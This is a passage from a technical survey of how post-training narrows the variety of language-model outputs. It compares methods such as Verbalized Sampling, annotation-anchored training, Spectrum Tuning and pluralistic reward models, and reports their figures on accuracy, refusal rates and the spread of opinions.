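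Asking for a list doesn't restore all the lost variety, however. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Asking a model for several stories in one context, and telling it to make them different, raised variety but left a gap to the base model, and the gap was wider in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more from Verbalized Sampling than smaller ones. Both can be true, because a model that has lost more variety can regain more and still have a wider gap left.

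### Facts and refusals in a list

Zhang and colleagues checked factual accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer. Averaged over nine models, the answer with the highest stated probability was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for an ordinary request. At least one of five answers was right for 44.8% of the questions, compared with 43.0%. Someone who reads only the top answer therefore loses no accuracy. But the list also shows the user four other answers, and for 55% of the questions none of the five was right.

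A second test used 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as a request to name a US state. Across 100 answers, ordinary prompting produced 10% of the possible right answers and Verbalized Sampling produced 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell from almost 100% to 96%, with or without the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues treat this as no loss of quality. The drop is minor for someone who wants many options, but the added wrong answers are harmful variability, which was almost absent when the model gave single answers.

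On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 98.2% of the time when asked directly, 97.5% with Verbalized Sampling and 97.2% with a plain list. Refusal rates differed more between models than between these methods, so the drop could be chance. The averages don't show how often a list of refusals also contained a harmful answer, which matters because an attacker now gets five attempts per message. The variety among the refusals was useful. When asked how to start a forest fire, a model gave a plain refusal, a warning that arson is illegal and dangerous, and an appeal to protect forests.

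### Tags that carry the variety

Springer and colleagues build the variety into training with a method called annotation-anchored training. Before pretraining, another language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as its topic, setting and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text, so it picks up the wide range of subjects in its pretraining data.

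SFT then trains the model on prompts followed by tags and a response, but the tags don't count towards the training loss. The model learns to write a good response for given tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", which the user doesn't see, and then writes a story to match.

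Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of story features such as location, genre and imagery.

| Version | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Same model, no tags before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

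The method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, but only about 56% at 1B. Without the tags, variety fell back to roughly the level of ordinary SFT, so the gain depends on the tags. The 2.5B model averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT.

In the same work, Springer and colleagues ran a firmer test than the Olmo comparison, training models on equally large sets of short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Annotation-anchored training weakened this link, and it almost removed the equivalent link when the training sets varied in persona instead of topic.

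A developer would have to repeat pretraining to use this method, because adding tags only at the SFT stage recovered little variety. The method also isn't preference tuning, and it is an open question whether the tags would stay varied through a later round of DPO. DPO could narrow the choice of tags unless they were also left out of its loss.

### A plan at one temperature, the text at another

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) also puts a short plan before the answer, but uses temperature to control variety. The model writes an intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature and then the full text at a lower one. Changing one keyword from "ghost ship" to "bakery" changes the whole story, while the lower temperature keeps the sentences coherent. A short plan is also less likely to contain nonsense. At the 1% risk per token from the earlier example, 90% of ten-token plans would contain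 none, compared with 13% of 200-token answers.

This is the only method in this group that its developers combined with preference tuning. They used a Llama model to add keywords to every assistant turn in a public set of preference pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result with SFT and DPO. The resulting model earned a higher reward than a model trained with ordinary DPO at any given level of diversity. The reward model was trained on the same preference data, so the test shows that the varied answers still suited those preferences, but it doesn't show that they were true.

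The team also scored both models' answers for 15 undesirable traits, including toxicity, threats and incoherence. The model with intents did at least as well as the ordinary DPO model on nine traits and worse on six. These scores come from ordinary conversations and don't measure refusals.

For programming problems, the team used prompts instead of DPO. Adding intents reduced the number of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved with one attempt each from 34 to 30 out of 182, but increased the number it solved with ten attempts from 48 to 55. Results could be worse on factual questions than on code, because the plan would probably contain the answer itself. If the high temperature produced "Sydney", the second step would write a fluent sentence around it.

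### Two modes in one model

In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to have a normal mode and a high-entropy mode. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, turns on the high-entropy mode. They trained the model with GRPO on maths problems with checkable answers, so this is not preference tuning either.

In normal mode, the reward depends only on correctness. In high-entropy mode, training also favors tokens to which both modes assign low probability. A cap on this bonus prevents it from turning the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. Each mode also learns from the other's answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. GPT-5 scored the originality of stories out of 100.

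| Version | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Token entropy, in bits | Story originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 74.4% | 0.45 | 48.6 |
| Normal mode | 58.9% | 75.4% | 0.70 | 48.5 |
| High-entropy mode | 53.7% | 73.0% | 0.88 | 55.3 |

The high-entropy mode wrote more original stories but answered fewer questions correctly, so the two modes suit different tasks, as they should. The normal mode became slightly more accurate, but its token entropy also rose, so it is unclear whether its answers to a repeated question became more consistent.

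Before training, the same system prompt hardly changed the model's entropy. Verbalized Sampling succeeds with a prompt alone, but Yao and colleagues' prompt asks for unusual thinking in a single answer, so the model cannot see its other answers and make this one different.

The trained switch depends partly on the prompt's wording, and it can increase variety but does little to make answers more consistent. A reworded version of the prompt raised entropy by 0.09 bits, half as much as the original. A prompt asking for low entropy lowered it by only 0.02 bits.

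### When the switch is in the wrong position

| Method | What turns variety on | Factual or reasoning tests | Tests on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | A request for a list with probabilities | Top answer as accurate as before, some wrong items in lists | Refusals at 97.5%, against 98.2% |
| Annotation-anchored training | Tags that the model writes before every answer | Benchmark accuracy about the same as SFT | None in the main experiments |
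| Intent Factored Generation | A higher temperature for the plan | Fewer programs right on the first attempt | Trait scores only |
| Policy Split | A system prompt | Accuracy lower in high-entropy mode | None in the main experiments |

Turning variety on for a factual question is a worse mistake than leaving it off for a story, because a user who gets a familiar plot can ask for another but may not notice a false answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and lists Canberra with a probability of 0.90, Sydney with 0.07 and Melbourne with 0.03. An application that picks one answer according to these probabilities will be wrong 10% of the time, and one that picks evenly from the list will be wrong two-thirds of the time. The tail version of Verbalized Sampling asks for answers with probabilities below 0.10, which rules out Canberra and leaves only wrong answers.

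These drawbacks are a good reason to make the stable mode the default. But that default doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because someone with a dangerous request can turn variety on. A developer who offers a high-variety mode needs to test refusals with repeated attempts in that mode as well as in the default. Verbalized Sampling is the only one of the four methods with a reported refusal rate, and that rate is only an average.

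### People who send a plain request

Verbalized Sampling and Policy Split mostly don't help people who don't know to switch them on. Someone who types "Write me a short story about a lighthouse" still gets the same ghost-ship story as everyone else. The ordinary chat format may even make this worse by acting as a label that favors similar answers. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's narrow the range of answers to open-ended requests, even at high temperatures.

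An application can request variety on the user's behalf. A story-writing service could ask the model for five plots, have ordinary software pick one at random, and show the user only that one. This takes more computation and time, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. If every list contained the same five plots, two users would get the same one 20% of the time instead of nearly always, but a million users would still share only five plots.

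Zhang and colleagues' diversity scores don't show how much lists differ from one user to the next. Each score is the average distance over all pairs among 30 answers, which came from six lists of five. If all six lists were identical, only 75 of the 435 pairs would match, and the score would be 17% lower than if all 30 answers differed equally from one another.

Annotation-anchored training addresses the objection more directly, because the model writes its own tags for every request and people get variety without asking. But this removes the stable default, so the tags have to stay the same when a question has one right answer. Springer and colleagues recommend tags that describe only the choices a prompt leaves open. For a lighthouse story, these could be the setting and the characters, while a question about Australia's capital leaves almost nothing to choose. Their benchmark scores suggest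 that the tags did little harm to accuracy, but don't show whether the model would give the same fact each time someone asked.

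## Training on whole distributions of answers

A developer can also set the range of answers by collecting many acceptable answers to the same kind of request and training the model to give each one about as often as it appears in the collection. This is supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, and it needs no bonus for variety because the data determine the spread.

SFT teaches a model to copy the spread of answers in its examples. It caused most of the narrowing in Olmo 3, where the first round of SFT used answers from only two other models. The methods here also use SFT, but with examples that vary as much as the answers should.

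### How samples teach a 70–30 split

Suppose 70 of 100 customers order tea and 30 order coffee, and a model learns from the list of orders. SFT minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each order. If the model gives tea a probability of q, the loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q). This gives q = 0.7, so the model minimizes its loss by matching the customers' split.

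Now suppose the model suggests a drink and earns one point whenever the suggestion matches a random customer's order. If it suggests tea with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. The reward is highest when the model always suggests tea.

| Probability of tea | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
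| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

With a KL penalty, the split would also depend on β and the reference model.

Cross-entropy training reproduces mistakes just as accurately. If 30% of the sampled answers to the question about Australia's capital are Sydney, the model learns to answer Sydney 30% of the time. Dataset builders therefore have to make sure that each question with one right answer is paired only with that answer.

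### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Spectrum Suite, their dataset of more than 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Some tasks use data on how individuals differ, such as one person's survey answers or film ratings. Others use lists of interchangeable items, such as haikus or baby names, or random draws, such as coin flips. A few, such as quiz questions and school maths problems, have one right answer, so the model learns narrow distributions as well as wide ones from the same loss.

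Each training text starts with a task description, such as a request for a random country in Asia. Example outputs, such as Brunei, Lebanon and Singapore, follow in random order. If a task needs inputs, such as survey questions, each input comes before its output. The model is trained to predict the outputs, and the loss excludes the description and inputs.

When the model predicts the first output, it sees only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit, in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones. In 20% of the texts, the description is left out and the model isn't trained to predict the first output, so it has to work out the task from the examples alone.

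Sorensen and colleagues made only one pass over the data, because a model that sees the same samples many times can start to memorize them instead of estimating how common each kind of answer is. They trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on tasks from sources not used in training.

### What ordinary post-training does to steerability

Sorensen and colleagues also used the suite to measure in-context steerability, a model's ability to adjust its answer probabilities to new information in the prompt. For example, a steerable model given twenty of someone's survey answers should predict the next one better than it could without them. This matters for useful diversity because many users want an answer that suits them rather than a random one from a wide range.

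They compared each family's base model with its developer's instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, with no significant change in almost all the others. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what the developers had trained for. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The instruction-tuned models could still identify a task from examples, but they were worse at using examples to override their prior predictions.

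Instruction tuning damaged the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. When Gemma predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell only from 42.1% for the base model to 40.4% for the instruction-tuned one, but the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The higher loss means that the instruction-tuned model gave much lower probabilities, on average, to the answers people chose.

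These comparisons don't show how much of the harm came from preference tuning. The instruction-tuned models had been through all of their developers' post-training, and Sorensen and colleagues did not test the stages separately.

### What Spectrum Tuning improved

On multiple-choice tasks, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy mostly stayed the same, with three gains and two losses. Of the base, instruction-tuned and Spectrum-tuned versions, the Spectrum-tuned one had the lowest calibration error in 9 of 15 cases. For Gemma on the World Values Survey, its calibration error was 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the base model and 0.223 for the instruction-tuned one.

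Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks to measure variety, each with many right answers that a program could check. They sampled 100 outputs per task and counted the distinct valid ones. They also tested how closely each model's probabilities matched a known distribution, such as the mix of colors in an urn or how a group of people answered a question. They measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table gives averages over the three model families.

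| Version | Divergence from the target | Distinct valid outputs, description only | Distinct valid outputs, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

Given only a description, the base models produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time. The instruction-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time but kept repeating themselves. The Spectrum-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. They gave users many more usable alternatives than the instruction-tuned models did, but also somewhat more invalid answers. Any two different strings counted as distinct, so some of the alternatives may be rewordings of others.

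The data mattered as well as the method. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same procedure on 3,900 texts from tasks that mostly had one right answer, the models produced 12.7 distinct valid outputs from a description. With the same number of texts from Spectrum Suite, the models produced 21.8.

In another test with Gemma, people judged whether answers to open-ended chat requests were valid. On the *NoveltyBench* prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model gave a larger number of distinct valid answers than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. On a second set of prompts, it did no better than the base model, partly because it often ignored requirements such as "In five words".

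### What Spectrum Tuning gives up

Spectrum Tuning improves a base model's spread of answers without turning it into a good assistant. The results for Gemma are typical.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 6.9 | 53.8 | 5.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 43.6 | 80.6 | 40.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 44.8 | 59.2 | 45.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.3 | 61.0 | 51.6 |

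The Spectrum-tuned model is about as accurate as the base model and clearly less accurate than the instruction-tuned one. These tests also don't show whether it gives the same factual answer each time someone asks the same question.

Safety is a larger gap, because Sorensen and colleagues did not train their models to refuse requests or test whether they would. They say the models always try to follow the description and examples, whatever the content, and suggest that an extended version could learn to refuse requests that break a policy.

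### Moving variety up or down to a target

Some models vary their answers too much, at least on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether SFT can correct both too little variety and too much. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, or the sum of p² for answers with probabilities p. Dividing the model's collision probability by the target's gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model repeats itself too much and below 1 when it varies too much.

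The report's two standard prompts show why a target is useful. Suppose a model names Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%. Its collision probability is 0.82, while the target, where every answer is Canberra, has a collision probability of 1. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the target's is 0.82, so the model varies too much. Suppose the same model also writes four lighthouse plots with probabilities of 0.83, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03, while human writers use all four equally often. The ratio is then 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, so the model varies too little. Training on samples from both targets would make the capital answers more alike and the lighthouse plots more varied, with the same loss and no label for either prompt.

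Skobelev and colleagues prove that a close enough fit must correct the spread. Their bound is

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

where C is the collision probability. The KL term is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value, so reducing the SFT loss also tightens the bound. If the excess is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. For long texts, however, the excess adds up over all the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token story has a total excess of 2, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

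With too little data, SFT can make answers too alike or too varied. Suppose the right split is 50–50, and half the training runs produce 60–40 while the other half produce 40–60. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50, so random error makes answers too alike. Systematic error can make them too varied, for example when a model starts with a nearly even spread and has not yet learned which answers are common.

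The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models. When trained on the most data, all four ended within 2% of the human collision level on opinion surveys. But one that had started almost exactly at that level overshot to 2.22 times it after training on a small dataset.

The only clear cases of too much variety came from programming. Skobelev and colleagues trained the models on Python programs that a contest site had accepted, then sampled 32 programs per problem. Long programs rarely match exactly, so the team measured how similar the programs' structures were, ignoring variable names and comments. The table compares each model on the same problems before and after training.

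| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

All four ratios moved closer to 1, from above for the Gemma models and from below for the Qwen models. The Qwen results are less reliable. The ratio counts only programs that Python can read, and the 4B model rarely produced one before training. By default, the 4B model also reasoned before answering and the 2B model did not, so the starting ratios partly reflect that difference in settings.

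The experiment also doesn't show that training removed errors, because Skobelev and colleagues did not check whether the models' programs solved the problems. Even the distributions can differ when the ratio is 1. If 70% of people choose tea and 30% choose coffee, while a model chooses coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, both have a collision probability of 0.58. On the surveys, they also compared the distributions directly and found that they were closer after training for every model. They trained a separate version of each model for each dataset, so they did not test whether one model can reduce variety on some prompts while increasing it on others.

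### When training favors one side

Less variety by default does little harm if users can still get something else by asking. For example, a model might suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it switches when a user says they are vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models can still switch in this way after training that always favors one side.

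The researchers used about 3,000 questions on everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values, such as personal choice and loyalty to a group. They trained models to favor one value. They then asked the models new questions, both without specifying a value and with instructions to follow each value in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

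After one-sided SFT, Llama 3.1 chose the answer expressing the trained value on nearly every multiple-choice question, whatever the instructions. It also became much worse at recognizing which answer expressed which value. Dierking and colleagues then trained it further with SFT on recognition questions alone, such as which of two answers better fits a stated principle.

| Llama 3.1 | Chooses the trained value by default | Steerable questions | Follows instructions in its own words, 1–7 |
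|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 6.28 |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 5.85 |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 6.63 |

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. When asked to argue for the value that training had opposed, it still scored 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a model look less flexible than it is in conversation.

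Recognition training restored the options while mostly keeping the default, so a model can have a stable default and still be steerable. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. The model gave more malformed answers after this training, and in one of the twelve training runs only 21% of its free-text answers were usable.

Preference tuning had similar effects. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained value by default at every strength of the KL penalty (β). The model could still be steered on more than 80% of questions at β = 2, but on fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. A strong penalty therefore preserved the model's ability to switch sides but not the range of its default answers. With RLHF on Llama 3.1, however, steerability fell at every β when the model answered in its own words, and the runs with the weakest penalties ended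 up among the most steerable.

Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with inconsistent preference data. With the weakest penalty, the model chose the favored value by default 92% of the time when every training label supported it, 93% when a random 25% of the labels supported the other value, and still 70% when 45% did. A sizeable minority of the labels therefore had little effect on the model's default answers.

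### Before, during or after preference tuning

If a developer trains on distributions first, the resulting model becomes the reference for preference tuning. By the odds formula, a 70–30 split then stays the same if both answers earn the same reward. If the more common answer earns 0.2 more, the split becomes about 95–5 at β = 0.1. None of these three studies tests whether a distribution learned this way survives later preference tuning. The closest evidence is from Olmo 3, where SFT on broader sources raised the Instruct line's diversity and DPO then removed much of the gain.

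More preference data would not necessarily help. Skobelev and colleagues point out that part of the error in the spread of a preference-tuned model's answers can come from the training objective itself.

Training on distributions after preference tuning has more support. In the Spectrum Tuning results, models trained from instruction-tuned versions matched target distributions as well as those trained from base models, and produced nearly as many distinct valid outputs. Skobelev and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models. But neither group reports whether its models kept the chat skills and refusals from earlier training. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that giving the single best chat answer may fundamentally conflict with covering a whole distribution. If so, developers would need separate models or a way to combine them at inference time.

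Dierking and colleagues tried a mixture of the two. Their method, stance-distribution matching, is a form of RLHF, so it does count as preference tuning. It keeps the usual reward and KL penalty and adds a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a chosen mix of viewpoints. In theory, the share of answers expressing each viewpoint is then proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

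Suppose ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 turns a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in the model's answers, and the developer wants 50–50. With λ = 0.1, the majority view's share falls to 88%, and with λ = 0.9 it falls to 60%. Within each viewpoint, the relative probabilities of answers stay as RLHF left them, so the model still favors better-written arguments.

In tests on a Llama 3 8B model, the method rewarded one side of one value dimension while setting a target mix for another. In the first run, the model's probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target mix on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell only to 0.67, from 1.12, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the reward conflicted with the target.

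These runs show that preference tuning can narrow one kind of answer while widening another in the same model, although both kinds were matters of opinion. To avoid sampling each prompt many times, Dierking and colleagues measured the mix across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, so the runs don't show that a user who repeats a question will get different views.

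## Opinion questions and the spread of human views

A model can cover two opposing views evenly by explaining both in every answer or by arguing for each one half the time. Repeated answers look nearly identical under the first approach and contradict one another under the second. A developer has to choose between these approaches before judging whether tuning has removed useful diversity of opinion.

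*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerable model takes the perspective the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

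*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three aims to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Aim | What people get when they ask | Entropy over positions | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
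| Overton | All three positions in every answer | 0 | 0% |
| Steerable | The position that fits a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | 0 for the same priority | 0% for the same priority |
| Distributional | One position each, in the proportions 50–30–20 | 1.03 | 62% |

Low variation between samples therefore meets the first aim but not the third. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to achieve both.

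### Has post-training narrowed opinions?

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence in the previous section.

| Model | Distance from US answers, before and after post-training | Distance from Japanese answers, before and after |
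|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.33, 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.43 |

The US and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart. After post-training, the Llama 2 and Gemma models' answers were at least twice that far from the US answers, and their entropy had fallen. These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, and in Olmo 3, SFT caused most of the narrowing on value-laden prompts.

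In a larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were hand-picked, one balanced and two expressing opposite values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response. The main analysis used two value dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular reasoning versus religion and tradition, and individual autonomy versus economic and physical security.

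In every country, people's choices centered on the balanced responses but spread in all directions. The researchers then gave 21 models the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and their range covered only 41% of the people's scores. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security.

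### Variety inside a single answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from comparing separate answers. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short questions on controversial topics, sampling five answers to each. The average vocabulary overlap between answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. But GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as a plain "yes" or "no", while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long.

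Lake and colleagues then looked for information that appeared in the base model's answers but not in the chat model's. Most of it came from answers that GPT-4 had rated unhelpful. They conclude that post-training removed poor material and combined much of the rest into single answers.

This reply is convincing for some questions but does not explain all of the sameness. In the same test, GPT-3.5's answers were less than a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's and overlapped more, at 0.45. The comparison also measures against the base model, so it misses any view that the base model never gave. And in Zhang and colleagues' study, the models leaned to one side when a balanced response was possible. A model may present both sides when asked a yes-or-no question about a known controversy, but may not account for people who want a religious answer when asked for comfort after a loss.

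Preference tuning can also aim for Overton pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a set of community-specific models and another model to summarize their output. Ordinary RLHF may encourage such answers if raters like them, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's preference for assertive answers could have the opposite effect.

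### When one score hides a disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, however much people disagree about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or beliefs.

They prove that, with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who would choose it over each alternative. The score reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much they gain from it.

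Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, worth −1 to them, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it. The reward model therefore gives answers that mention the grant a lower score, and tuning amplifies the majority's preference. More data of the same kind wouldn't generally solve the problem, because comparisons don't measure how strongly each person feels.

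Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the raters' actual choices most likely. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

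Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which raters had done which. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement between raters. For the bell-curve version of DPL, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that DPL had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

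The team then used the predicted disagreement to build a more cautious reward model. It scores each answer by the first percentile of its predicted range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering dangerous requests.

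| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with a list of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL with a list of scores, first percentile used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only when the team used its lower end as the score. The result is about reward models, so it suggests but does not show that a language model trained with this cautious score would be safer.

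The same caution could reduce useful diversity on opinion questions. Suppose a bland answer has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while an answer that takes a clear position has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A cautious score based on the first percentile favors the bland answer, at about 0.27 to −0.56, even though raters score the other answer higher on average. DPL measures how much people disagree, but a developer must still decide whether the disagreement warns of harm or reflects a legitimate difference of opinion.

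### Rewards that match the share of people

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. For any pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first answer should equal the share of people who prefer it:

Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(y₁) > r_j(y₂)] ≈ share of people who prefer y₁

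Here α_j is the weight of reward function r_j, and the bracket equals 1 if that function gives y₁ the higher score and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people want tea suggested and 40% want coffee, the functions that score tea higher should have a total weight of 0.6.

The developer then tunes a separate language model on each reward function. To answer in proportion to the population, the system picks one of these models at random according to the weights. It can also show answers from all of them or let a user choose one, so the same set of models can serve all three aims.

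This design avoids amplifying the majority, which turned a 60–40 split into about 98–2 in the earlier example. With two reward functions, each model can favor its own side just as strongly while the system as a whole still gives a 60–40 split. In Halpern and colleagues' experiments, the sets of rewards matched people's preferences more closely than the best possible single ranking could. But a close match in the rewards doesn't guarantee that the tuned models' answers will have the same proportions.

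The method could also narrow factual answers without labeling the prompts, as long as nearly everyone prefers the right answer. It does worse when many people are mistaken. If 20% of raters prefer a false answer, ordinary tuning almost eliminates it, but tuning with a calibrated set of rewards leaves it in about 20% of responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population and still have a nearly calibrated set. This is only a partial safeguard, because the test averages disagreement over all prompts. A reward function could match most people's preferences about travel and cooking, favor dangerous medical advice, and still pass.

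*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims for proportional answers, but it works out which population shares are compatible with the comparison data. For example, if only 30% of people prefer an answer to one of its rivals, at most 30% can have it as their favorite. A setting moves the model from proportional answers towards the single answer that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. A developer could use the proportional end for opinions and the majority end for facts, but would need a way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

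### Raters can choose only from what they see

All these methods depend on candidate answers that express different views. If all four answers offer secular advice about grief, even a representative group of raters has no way to show that some of them wanted a religious answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. When they sampled four responses independently from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards tradition, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security. When they instead asked for four responses in a single request and told the model to represent diverse values, without naming these two, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. As with Verbalized Sampling, the model could offer alternatives that rarely appeared when it answered separately each time.

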